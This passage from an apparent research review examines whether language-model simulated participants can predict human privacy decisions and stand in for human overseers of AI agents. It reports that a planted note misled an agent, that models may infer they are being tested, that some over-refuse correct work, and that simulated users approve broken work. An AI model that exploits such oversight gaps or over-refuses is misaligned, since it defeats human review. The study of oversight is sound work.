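- Higher stakes make people look more closely. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. An experiment by Schechter and colleagues (2007), which Akhawe and Felt review, found the same in behaviour. Only 36% of people who logged in to a bank with their own passwords clicked through a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with fake passwords.
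- Experience can work in either direction. Firefox users who had installed the least finished test version, and who were probably more technical than most, clicked through 43% of identity warnings, compared with 32% for users of a more stable test version. Some of them may have known that the warning was a false alarm. Among the practitioners, 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, but one had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

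## Do simulated participants make people's privacy and security decisions?

Researchers have tested simulated privacy and security decisions in two ways. Some rerun published experiments with simulated participants to see whether they react to a change the way the human participants did. Others test whether a model can predict how each person answered questions about sharing their data.

### Thirty tests from fifteen studies

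Li and colleagues built a benchmark called SP-ABCBench from 15 studies of people. Four of its 30 tests cover attitudes, comparing simulated answers to privacy and security questionnaires with the published answers. Eleven cover behaviour. One of these tests whether simulated participants disclose more on a casual online quiz than on a formal survey, as people did in the original experiment. The other 15 cover coherence, or how answers relate to each other, such as whether participants who worry more about privacy also see more risk in giving out their data.

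Li and colleagues ran the tests on twelve models and scored each result from 0 to 100. With purely demographic personas, the models averaged between 50.4 and 63.6. Across all four kinds of persona, behaviour scored lowest at 56.1, followed by coherence at 59.2 and attitudes at 65.9.

Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. Letting GPT-5 reason more changed its score from 60.0 to 59.1. Li and colleagues suggest that hyper-accuracy may be the cause, since people often make hasty security decisions and capable models do not.

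The models' ranking also depended on the kind of persona. Gemini 3.0 Flash came first when personas described a general attitude to privacy, and eleventh when a model had written the personas for the particular test. The best model for one kind of persona may therefore not be the best for a designer using another kind.

An attitude score falls from 100 to 0 as the gap between the simulated and human averages grows from zero to two standard deviations. The average score of 65.9 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. If people's answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, the simulated average would be off by about 0.7 points.

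### What a high behaviour score means

The behaviour score is harder to interpret. For each test, Li and colleagues divide the share of simulated participants who do something under one condition by the share who do it under the other. They arrange the ratio so that a value above 1 agrees with the direction of the human result. If *r* is the ratio, the score is

50 × *r* when *r* is at most 1, and

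50 + 50 × ln *r* / ln 100 when *r* is above 1, with any ratio over 100 treated as 100.

The size of the human effect doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. These invented results show what that does to the score.

| Do it under the first condition | Do it under the second condition | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 40 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 54 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 58 |
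| 8% | 80% | 10 | 75 |
| 1% | 63% | 63 | 95 |

Suppose people went from 50% to 70%. A simulation that reproduced both figures exactly would score 54, and one that went from 1% to 63% would score 95. A simulation in which the change had no effect would still score 50.

Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests. To score that high, a behaviour must be at least 63 times as common under the second condition as under the first, which is possible only if fewer than 1.6% of the simulated participants do it under the first. Real differences between designs are usually much smaller. When Hossain and colleagues compared four approval prompts, the worst had an unsafe approval rate of 55.0% and the best 24.2%, a ratio of 2.3. A perfect simulation of that difference would score 59.

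The paper's appendix doesn't resolve the problem. For five of the eleven behaviour tests, it adds that a result closer to the published figure indicates better alignment, but the paper doesn't print those figures and its formula doesn't use them. Unless the released code does something more, a high behaviour score shows that the simulated participants reacted strongly and in the right direction, but not that they reacted as much as people did. A score near the top is then better evidence that they exaggerated the human reaction than that they matched it.

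One ratio described in the appendix is also inverted. In the original experiment, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over what the researchers would publish. The listed ratio divides disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control, so a simulation that reversed the human finding would score above 50. This may only be a mistake in the write-up.

The median behaviour score was 51.5, equivalent to a ratio of 1.15, so in a typical test simulated participants hardly reacted to the change that had affected people. A very high score requires almost nobody to perform the behaviour in one of the two conditions. Neither pattern would help a designer estimate how much a new warning will change what people do.

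The score also makes it hard to judge attempts to improve the simulation. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to weigh convenience, trust and risk as ordinary people do, and behaviour scores rose by 3.1 points on average across four models. The simulated reactions could have become more lifelike or just larger. Coherence scores, which do use published figures, rose by 3.4 points, so there may have been some improvement. But the prompt told the model how people behave: "If a request feels clear, familiar, and low-effort, it's normal to go along." Following this instruction doesn't show that the model could have predicted the behaviour itself.

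None of the 30 tests involves a security warning or an approval prompt. The behaviour tests include buying batteries from shops with different privacy ratings, choosing between an anonymous and a traceable gift card, and signing up for mobile coupons. The tests closest to an oversight interface involve a sign-up page and a social network's visibility setting. Each simulated participant responds once, so the tests can't measure how attention falls over repeated prompts.

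They also point out details that participants would otherwise have to notice themselves. In the shopping test, the model receives a picture of the search results, but the accompanying text points out the privacy ratings and explains that more green boxes mean better privacy. In the test of personalised adverts, participants who see generic adverts can open the settings to "review" personalisation, while those who see personalised ones can open them to "opt out". If more of the second group open the settings, the reason could be the adverts or the wording of the option.

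### A persona can create or remove an effect

One of the behaviour tests shows how much the result can depend on the persona. Simulated participants saw a picture of a website's sign-up page, with or without a link to a privacy policy, and chose whether to give real or fake details. The original study found that people disclose more when the link is there.

Li and colleagues first used personas that described a general attitude to privacy. The link had no effect, since at least 99 of 100 simulated participants gave fake details whether or not they saw it. When they switched to personas written with this test in mind, all 100 participants without the link gave fake details but only 21 of 100 with it did, a difference of 79 percentage points.

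Li and colleagues say the second result closely matches the published effect, but they don't report the human percentages. It would be remarkable if, in a group of people, nobody gave real details without the link and 79% did with it. The result still gets a perfect score, because the ratio of 79 to 0 is infinite and the formula treats anything above 100 as perfect.

Personas written for the test don't always help. In the comparison of a casual quiz and a formal survey, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.1 with demographic personas and 1.1 with personas written for the test. The scoring formula implies that the demographic personas disclosed about 11 times as often on the quiz as on the survey, while those written for the test disclosed about 48 times as often on the survey as on the quiz. One of these distrusted the quiz because "I don't know who's asking these questions".

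Tailoring personas can also remove the differences between people. One questionnaire item asks whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With personas that described a general attitude to privacy, 461 of 759 simulated participants gave the highest answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With tailored personas, 754 gave the highest answer and only one mentioned lacking the equipment.

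The same thing could easily happen in a test of the two prompts for emailing report.csv. Personas described as wary of sharing data might refuse the email under both designs, which would make stating the consequence seem useless. Personas described as careful about where a file's contents came from might approve under design A and refuse under design B, which would make stating the consequence seem to work perfectly. Either result would come from the choice of persona. Trying several kinds of persona would at least reveal the problem, although an effect that appears with all of them could still be larger or smaller than the effect on real people.

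### Predicting what a particular person would share

Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested how well models predict individuals' answers. They took 200 participants from each of five published studies on privacy and AI, for a total of 1,000 people and 9,400 answers. They gave nine models up to three kinds of information about each person (demographics, experience with AI, and general attitudes to privacy) and asked them to answer the study's questions about sharing data as that person would. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's answer exactly on a four-point or five-point scale, or came within 15 points of it on a scale from 0 to 100.

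The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 40.4% of the answers right with a description of the person and 36.3% with no information about them. The gain nearly disappeared when Flemings and Annavaram also counted neighbouring answers on a five-point scale as correct. Gemini then got 62.7% with the description and 62.3% without it.

As in SP-ABCBench, larger models and more reasoning made little difference. Prompts based on theories of how people make privacy decisions didn't help either.

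One of the five studies examined decisions similar to those in approval prompts. Its participants set permissions for an AI assistant to share data, such as trip dates with a weather app or an account password with a banking app. They had four options: always allow, always refuse, allow once and be asked again, or refuse once and be asked again. Gemini predicted 42.7% of these answers correctly. Always predicting the most common answer to each question would have been correct 54.0% of the time.

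The same rule beat Gemini in all five studies, with an average of 48.8%. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because Flemings and Annavaram calculated the most common answers from all the participants in each study, including those whose answers they then predicted, while Gemini was given nobody's answers. Still, the result suggests that Gemini's main weakness was that it was poor at predicting what people in general would choose. A designer who has enough human answers to apply the rule already knows much of what the simulation was meant to show.

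People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to simulate. Flemings and Annavaram sorted participants into five groups by privacy concern and AI experience, and averaged the results of four models. When given a description of the person, the models got 36.5% and 37.3% right for the two most experienced groups, and between 39.3% and 42.4% for the other three. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models treat heavy AI use as a sign that someone is happy to share data with AI, when such people may be more restrictive.

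The gaps are small, and the measure of experience is rough: under the published scoring rule, a person whose health data has leaked seems to count as more experienced with AI. But if the finding holds, it is a problem for testing approval prompts with simulated participants, because people who supervise agents all day are likely to be in the group that models predict worst.

### Learning from past decisions

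Models predict a person's decisions much better when they can see that person's earlier ones. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Narriva, a method that turns a person's earlier answers into a short written persona. A language model drafts several personas, and a second model uses each one to predict the answers it was based on. The method keeps the draft that predicts best, and a third model suggests corrections for the next round. In one dataset, this shortened each person's record from about 8,900 tokens to about 430 with little loss of accuracy.

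That dataset came from a survey of 1,737 people about smart home assistants. Each person judged well over a hundred cases of an assistant sharing a type of data with a recipient. Narriva built each persona from about 116 of these judgements and predicted around 30 others with up to 87% accuracy.

The questions were repetitive, which Fawaz and colleagues think made them easier to predict. Some also had an obvious answer. One was about sharing a thermostat's history with an entertainment feature, such as one that recites Star Wars quotes. The method predicted 50 of 54 people's answers correctly, but 47 of the 54 had called the sharing unacceptable, so predicting that answer for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. The method got 41 of 58 right on sharing sleeping hours with a health feature, where opinion was more divided.

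Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, ran the permissions study that Flemings and Annavaram later used. They had 203 people in the US imagine training a personal assistant in 2049. They wanted to predict permissions so that an agent would not have to keep interrupting its user. Their system gave OpenAI's o3-mini a description of the person and that person's earlier decisions. It also added confident predictions from a second model, which had learned from people who made similar choices.

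The system was right 66.9% of the time when it had none of the person's earlier decisions. Accuracy rose to 77.7% with decisions on one to four of the person's requests to the assistant, and to 85.1% with the full history, which covered four to 16 requests. When Wu and colleagues accepted only the most confident predictions, accuracy reached 94.4%, but the system then decided only about a quarter of the cases.

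Fawaz and colleagues also describe *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp and colleagues, 2025), a study of app permissions that gave the model users' own statements instead of a long history. When the prompt included a statement such as "I am very careful about sharing information", the model's choices matched users' decisions up to 88% of the time.

These averages hide large differences between people. Wu and colleagues' system was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of people it predicted best, and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. People who were harder to predict tended to be more willing to share in some areas of life than in others. Fawaz and colleagues likewise found that predictable people followed firm rules, such as never sharing their location, while unpredictable people gave neutral or conflicting answers. A panel of simulated users might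 therefore represent people with simple rules well but misrepresent people who decide case by case. An approval prompt is most useful to the second group, since someone who always refuses doesn't need to read it.

### Why the accuracies can't be compared

The 42.7% and 85.1% figures come from the same permissions study, and much of the difference between them is due to scoring. They therefore don't show that one method is twice as good as another.

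| Test | Possible answers | What the model had | Accuracy | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemings and Annavaram, agent permissions | 4 | Description of the person | 42.7% | 54.0% (most common answer to each question) |
| Wu and colleagues, no history | 2 | Description of the person | 66.9% | 69.3% (always share) |
| Wu and colleagues, full history | 2 | Description, past decisions, similar people's choices | 85.1% | 69.3% (always share) |
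| Fawaz and colleagues, smart home assistants | 2 | About 116 past answers | 87% | – |

The number of possible answers matters most, because guessing at random is right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. Flemings and Annavaram kept all four permission options. Wu and colleagues kept only "always share" and "never share". Fawaz and colleagues dropped the neutral answers from a five-point scale and grouped the rest as acceptable or unacceptable.

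Dropping answers also makes the task easier, because the people who remain have made up their minds. When the task needed the data, 33.8% of the answers in the study by Wu and colleagues were "always share" and 10.7% were "never share". More than half were one of the two "ask me next time" options, which the study's accuracy figure leaves out. These are the cases in which an agent would show an approval prompt.

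The second problem is the base rate, meaning how common each answer is. Of the 7,563 decisions that Wu and colleagues kept, 5,244 were to share, so a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than their system was without any history. With the full history, their system was right 85.1% of the time. That is a real achievement, but a more modest one than the figure alone suggests, because the system still made about half as many wrong decisions as the always-share program would have (14.9% compared with 30.7%).

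A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. The system built by Wu and colleagues would have shared 15.2% of the data that people said never to share, and withheld 14.8% of the data they said always to share. For a safety interface, wrongly sharing data is usually the more serious error.

People also made unwise decisions. Participants who wrongly believed a task needed some piece of data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Simulated participants used to test a prompt should make this mistake as often as people do, or the prompt will look safer than it is. An assistant that decides for its user should avoid the mistake, so it shouldn't be judged by the same accuracy score, which would reward it for copying its user's errors.

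### What people say and what they do

People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. A persona built from stated attitudes may therefore behave more cautiously than the person it represents.

The experiments by Fawaz and colleagues seem to support this. When they built personas from general attitudes instead of earlier sharing decisions, accuracy on the smart home data fell from 87% to 67%. The comparison is uneven, because they had only 16 attitude questions per person and about 116 sharing decisions. But in a study of people's willingness to share biometric data, such as fingerprints, personas based on only 12 earlier sharing answers were more accurate (63%) than personas based on 62 attitude answers (50%). The number of questions can't explain that result, though the earlier sharing answers had an advantage because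 they closely resembled the ones to be predicted.

Flemings and Annavaram also attribute some of their models' errors to the privacy paradox, because attitudes alone often predicted less well than experience with AI. But the differences could be tiny. Gemini 3 Flash got 39.3% right with experience and 38.6% with attitudes, while Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with attitudes (38.0%) than with experience (37.8%). These results are weak evidence that attitudes mislead the models. They better support the conclusion that neither kind of information helps the models much.

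Personas based on attitudes may stay accurate for longer than those based on behaviour. Fawaz and colleagues built personas from a 2014 Pew survey and used them to predict how answers would be distributed in a 2023 one. They measured the overlap between the predicted and real distributions, where 1 is a perfect match. Personas based on attitudes reached 0.81, while those based on behaviour reached 0.68. When the personas were built from the 2023 survey, the scores were 0.74 for attitudes and 0.78 for behaviour. Privacy habits may have changed with the technology while people's values stayed much the same. However, the 2014 survey provided only four or five behaviour questions per person, compared with about 37 on attitudes, so the difference may have little to do with time. Habits of supervising AI agents are newer and could change faster.

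PrivacySim, Narriva and the system built by Wu and colleagues were tested only on what people say, not on observed choices. Fawaz and colleagues count willingness to share data as behaviour, and acknowledge that their results are confined to surveys. Of the five studies in PrivacySim, only one asked people how often they actually shared data. The others asked what they found acceptable or appropriate, whether they agreed with various statements, or what permissions they would give an imaginary assistant. These results mostly show a gap between general opinions and answers about particular cases. The gap between those answers and what people actually do could be just as large, and Felt and colleagues found signs of such a gap among Android users.

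None of the three projects changed the interface and checked whether the predictions changed along with people's choices. Fawaz and colleagues propose using their personas to try out different versions of a screen, but they tested the personas only on survey questions. Someone's past decisions may show that she usually lets an agent email the auditor, but not whether she would stop if she read in the prompt that report.csv contained raw invoice rows, unless she has faced a similar warning before.

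## What happens when a model plays the human overseer?

Language models can be good at deciding whether an agent's action should go ahead, and some companies already use them to review agents' actions. A simulated participant, however, needs to decide as well or as badly as people do.

In Anthropic's comparison, its classifier caught 89% of the commands, while human testers caught only 13.6% of the same commands. A designer who had used the classifier's catch rate to predict that of human reviewers would have been off by about 75 percentage points.

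Anthropic did not ask the classifier to imitate a person, so this was not a failed simulation. But for a similar model to act as a realistic reviewer, a persona would have to make it miss most of what it can detect, and miss as much as human reviewers do under each design.

Yan's simulated day offers a second comparison. Before the study, a model sorted the day's 18 actions into those the agent could take without asking and those it should refer to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 required ones. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. This model wasn't playing a person either, and referring an action to the user is a milder step than refusing it.

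### Why a model may decide differently

A model processes every word of a prompt, whereas many people skim. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models catch errors when the evidence is on the screen. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended something that had to meet several criteria, such as a French restaurant with low prices, good food and good service. Half of the recommendations failed to meet one criterion, and a customer review showed this. The models rejected more than 99% of these flawed recommendations, and in 98% of those cases they named the right criterion. Only models took part, but a person skimming seven reviews could easily miss a complaint about an $80 meal.

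Models also don't tire. Anthropic's classifier blocked roughly the same share of dangerous commands however long the session was, while the testers' catch rate fell in longer sessions. People usually have a competing task, such as finishing the code. None of these comparisons gave the model one, so they can't show whether a competing task would make it careless.

Developers train models to notice harm, which may make a simulated reviewer refuse too much. Some models in *Beyond Accuracy* rejected many correct recommendations, especially when the assistant added an account of the steps it had supposedly taken. As that account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described only partly fixed the problem. The two Anthropic models barely reacted to the longer accounts. Training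 may not be the only cause, because the instructions told every model that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

Chen and colleagues interpret this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity, a reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad, and the criterion, the amount of doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting something. The longer accounts made the models reject work on weaker grounds, though the models could still catch errors.

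A shift like that could spoil a test of the two prompts for emailing report.csv. Design B has more text than design A, so if a simulated reviewer refuses more often whenever there is more to read, B will lower unsafe approvals even if its extra sentence is useless. Checking legitimate approvals would reveal this, because they would fall too. For the most susceptible model, the legitimate approval rate would have fallen from 42% to 4%. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people's legitimate approvals also fell as the prompts became more detailed, but only by about six percentage points.

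These studies did not measure two other possible differences. A model may refuse the dangerous command because it infers that the command is a test. It may also miss the same problems as the agent it reviews. In the invoice example, a planted note misled the agent, and a reviewer built on the same model might fail to detect the problem. The simulation would then approve requests that some people would catch, the opposite of the error in Anthropic's comparison. Earlier research reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that models rate their own outputs more highly because those outputs are more familiar to them. However, that research concerned grading, and an approval prompt may not produce the same effect.

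### Whether to rely on an AI's answer

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with people on a decision closer to approval. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and chose whether to use the full answer or look it up themselves. Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to several openly available models. The table gives the share of answers relied on for college mathematics, one of five subjects.

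| Participants | Strong certainty | Moderate certainty | Weak certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 94.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 5.2% | 9.2% | 0% |

People relied on an answer much more when it sounded certain. Phi relied on nearly every answer, and the other two models relied on almost none. A designer therefore can't correct for simulated overseers' behavior by assuming they are always too careful.

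Wang and Hu then tried larger models and measured the probability that each one assigned to relying on the answer. The best model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Another, Qwen 72B, was off by 30.9 points but ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.87). Most of that order comes from the large effect of certainty. On the much smaller differences between subjects, even the best model was off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6.

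These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the ones in the table had no persona. Newer models might do better. Only group results from the experiment were published, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions appeared with which level of certainty.

### Adding fatigue by formula

If a model doesn't tire, a designer can try to add fatigue afterwards. Turan (2026) did this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to study how many of a coding agent's actions a person should review.

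Turan first had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each labelled 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan takes this as evidence that no single correct label exists. That may well be true, but the reviewers disagreed at least partly because Turan described them differently. Reviewers with more similar descriptions would probably have agreed more, so the 0.52 doesn't measure how much three people would disagree. Turan acknowledges that the simulated reviewers are only a proxy for people.

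The fatigue comes from a separate formula. If ℓ is the number of requests a person has reviewed so far, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to slip. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th request. At a load of 50, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer catches half of the dangerous requests. Reliability reaches its floor of 0.2 at a load of 65.

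That floor of 0.2 means that Turan's reviewer, when most exhausted, is still more reliable than Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate averaged 13.6% and was 17% early in a session. Turan calls the model optimistic because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The proportional decline is more plausible. The modeled reviewer's reliability falls by 80%, from 1 to 0.2, and the testers' catch rate fell by about 70% over a session, from 17% to 5%.

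Turan's main finding is that sending more of an agent's actions to a reviewer can make the agent less safe. With a capacity of 25, sending the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, and sending every action let 57% through.

This follows almost directly from the formula. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has reached a load of 30, where reliability is 0.9, and ten more dangerous requests will arrive before reliability reaches its floor. Reviewing an extra request that has a 5% chance of being dangerous gains 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 catches on average. But it also lowers reliability by 0.02 for each of the ten later requests, which loses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 catches, so the extra review does more harm than good. If reliability never fell, extra review would lose no catches and could only help. Turan says that the result comes from the assumption and is not a finding about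 real people.

The formula also can't help a designer choose between prompt designs, because its only input is the number of requests. Fifty requests using design A produce the same simulated fatigue as fifty using design B. Vance and colleagues found that people's attention to permission warnings fell more slowly when the warnings kept changing appearance. To include that effect in the formula, a designer would first have to measure it in people.

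### Do model judges rank oversight methods as people do?

Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have compared human and model overseers directly. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. If model judges ranked the two methods as people do, researchers could test new methods much more cheaply.

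*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that some later experiments replaced human judges altogether with weak language models.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the subject and half were sceptical. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. GPT-4o then judged the same claims, either without a persona or with personas that matched the human judges' demographics and beliefs, and was more accurate after debate in both cases. Debate also led to higher accuracy with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

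After debates, the personas did not make GPT-4o's verdicts more like people's. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time and agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of claims. With personas, it was right up to 78.5% of the time, but agreement fell to 66.1%. Two judges who were right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated. After consultancies, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

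Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a reason to use model judges for oversight, but as a prediction of what people would decide, it is an error of more than eight points.

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), had less encouraging results. It used 100 questions on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and 507 people took part across its five human experiments. In some tests, a prompt gave the model judges a true or false general belief about the topic to imitate people's preconceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both debates and consultancies.

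| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs | 51.5% → 48.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

In all three rows, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but a team would draw different conclusions from the human and Claude results. Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but it appeared to leave Claude's unchanged or lower it. The gap between Claude's accuracy after debate and after consultancy was also too small to be significant. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, so the nine-point gap between their final scores is only about 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to establish the ranking for people either.

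The effect of debate also depended on the model. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Claude had far more knowledge of these topics than people did, and assigning it beliefs lowered its average accuracy to roughly the human level. But that average combined judges with true beliefs, who were right 91% of the time, and judges with false ones, who were right 13% of the time. After the debate, the figures were 93% and 8%, so the debate had moved both groups further towards their assigned beliefs. The model may have treated its assigned belief as an instruction to follow rather than an opinion it could revise. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers more readily, but the accuracy of its judges with false beliefs still rose only from 4% to 20%.

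Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. For both people and Claude, votes weighted by confidence were the most accurate, followed by simple majority votes and then group discussion, though the differences in final accuracy were mostly small. From before the debate to the final vote, accuracy rose by more than 19 points for people and about three points for three-judge Claude panels.

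### Simulated users who approve too easily

Models tend to find errors when told to look for them, but those told to play a user are often too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who needed help from an airline or shop agent. Thirty-one models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

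More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also wrote a persona prompt based on the differences they found. It made some behaviours more human, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, likewise concluded that simulated users may be unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents and can show demographic biases.

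*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to an approval decision. A real user had asked an agent for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, description and banner. The researchers replayed the session with a simulated user and two new agents, and the image tools failed for both agents. One agent drew the logo and banner in code and delivered two image files. The other delivered no files and wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

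This example is only one pair of conversations, and the simulated user did go on to ask the second agent for details it could use directly. In another replay, the simulated user dropped its profile's requirement for an 8K image and approved a 1920 by 1080 pixel file. Sometimes the researchers build in the agreement themselves, as in *SusBench*, where they instructed GPT-5-mini to say yes to permission requests.

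Simulated users can also be too expert, like the over-accurate participants that Aher and colleagues found. In a third replay, the real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user identified a coding mistake and explained how to fix it.

Common tests of realism can miss simulated users who approve work too easily. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that scores realism automatically, using a model to check whether the simulated user's messages are consistent with the profile, goal and knowledge in its prompt. A simulated user can score perfectly on this check and still accept work that a real person would reject.

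Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to approve broken work, then scored them with several existing sets of measures. Every measure they adapted from *VISTA* scored these users higher than ordinary simulated users in about 99% of comparisons between groups. Their own measure of behaviour across a group separated the two kinds of user perfectly when everyone in the group was overly approving, but did no better than chance when half or fewer were.

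A more promising approach starts from what a real person accepted and rejected. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, with a new agent in place of the original. A model first extracts what the developer wanted, what counted as success and what prompted each request. After each step by the new agent, a simulator checks the work against this information and writes the developer's next message.

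Kim and colleagues tested the *SWE-WhatIf* simulator by replaying 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One repeated the actions that the real developer had objected to, and the other avoided them. If the simulated developer is realistic, the second agent should be more successful or need fewer corrections. It did better on 52 tasks, did worse on 23, and tied on 14. With an older simulator that followed a script of the developer's messages, the second agent's advantage was too small to be significant. The scripted simulator at some point just accepted the agent's work or told the agent to carry on in 96% of replays, compared with 6% for *SWE-WhatIf*. However, in about half of its replays, *SWE-WhatIf* asked for extra work that the real developer had never requested.

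A person answering an approval prompt wants the job done but should also stop it if something is wrong, so errors towards approval and towards refusal both matter. A simulated participant may approve everything if its persona emphasises the deadline, or refuse far more than people do if its persona emphasises checking the agent's work.

### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have shown simulated and human participants the same agent approval prompt. Anthropic and Yan had models and people review the same actions, but the models weren't imitating anyone. The people in Rel-A.I. were deciding whether to trust an answer, not whether to let an agent act.

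The experiment by Hossain and colleagues would be worth repeating with models because its four interfaces are mostly text and the simulated approval rates could be compared with the human ones. But a model that reads everything might do equally well with the full log and the ledger, even if people find one easier to use.

People rated the workload at 27.3 with the brief description, and at 44.3 and 43.0 with the two fullest interfaces. A model taking part in a repeat of the study could produce such a rating, but it wouldn't have felt the effort that might lead a person to stop reading.

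## Can human data correct the errors of simulated participants?

Hullman and colleagues compare two ways of drawing conclusions about people from simulated answers. One is to show that a model matches people in some settings and then trust it in a related setting without human data. The other is statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with a sample of human answers to remove the model's bias. They argue that only calibration offers a statistical guarantee, and that this guarantee depends on assumptions researchers have to defend.

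### From old interfaces to a new one

Suppose a simulation came within three points of people's approval rates on 20 older approval prompts, and a team now wants to rely on it for design B, which warns that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. Hullman and colleagues give two conditions, taken from the economists Ludwig and colleagues, under which simulated answers could simply replace human ones.

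The first is that the model's training data include none of the material in question. Otherwise a good match on the older prompts may come from published results that the model has memorised. Developers of the largest models don't release their training data, so the team would have to run its check on prompts newer than the model.

The second condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Even small errors can violate it. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet using its labels biased the estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

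A simulated comparison of two designs is accurate only if the errors are the same on average under both. Accurate results on 20 older prompts are weak evidence of this if none of those prompts stated a consequence, as design B does, because the model may react to that sentence differently than people do. The team could check by showing design B to people, but then it would already have the answer it wanted from the simulation.

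One way to generalise from tested prompts to untested ones is to define the whole set in advance and test a random sample on people. For example, the team could define 600 prompts by combining five wordings, four layouts, ten actions and three levels of detail, then test a random 60. This gives a valid estimate of how well the model predicts responses across all 600, even if the model has memorised some of them. But the estimate is an average, so the model may still be badly wrong about individual prompts, and the estimate doesn't apply to designs outside the set.

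A model's average error can hide large errors on particular questions. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 961 survey questions. Half of the best model's squared error came from the 10% of questions it predicted worst. Checking against a second model wouldn't have exposed these failures, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

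### How calibration works

Calibration starts from the human result and adjusts it. Call one person facing one request a case. The team goes through four steps:

1. It records the answers *Y* of *n* people.
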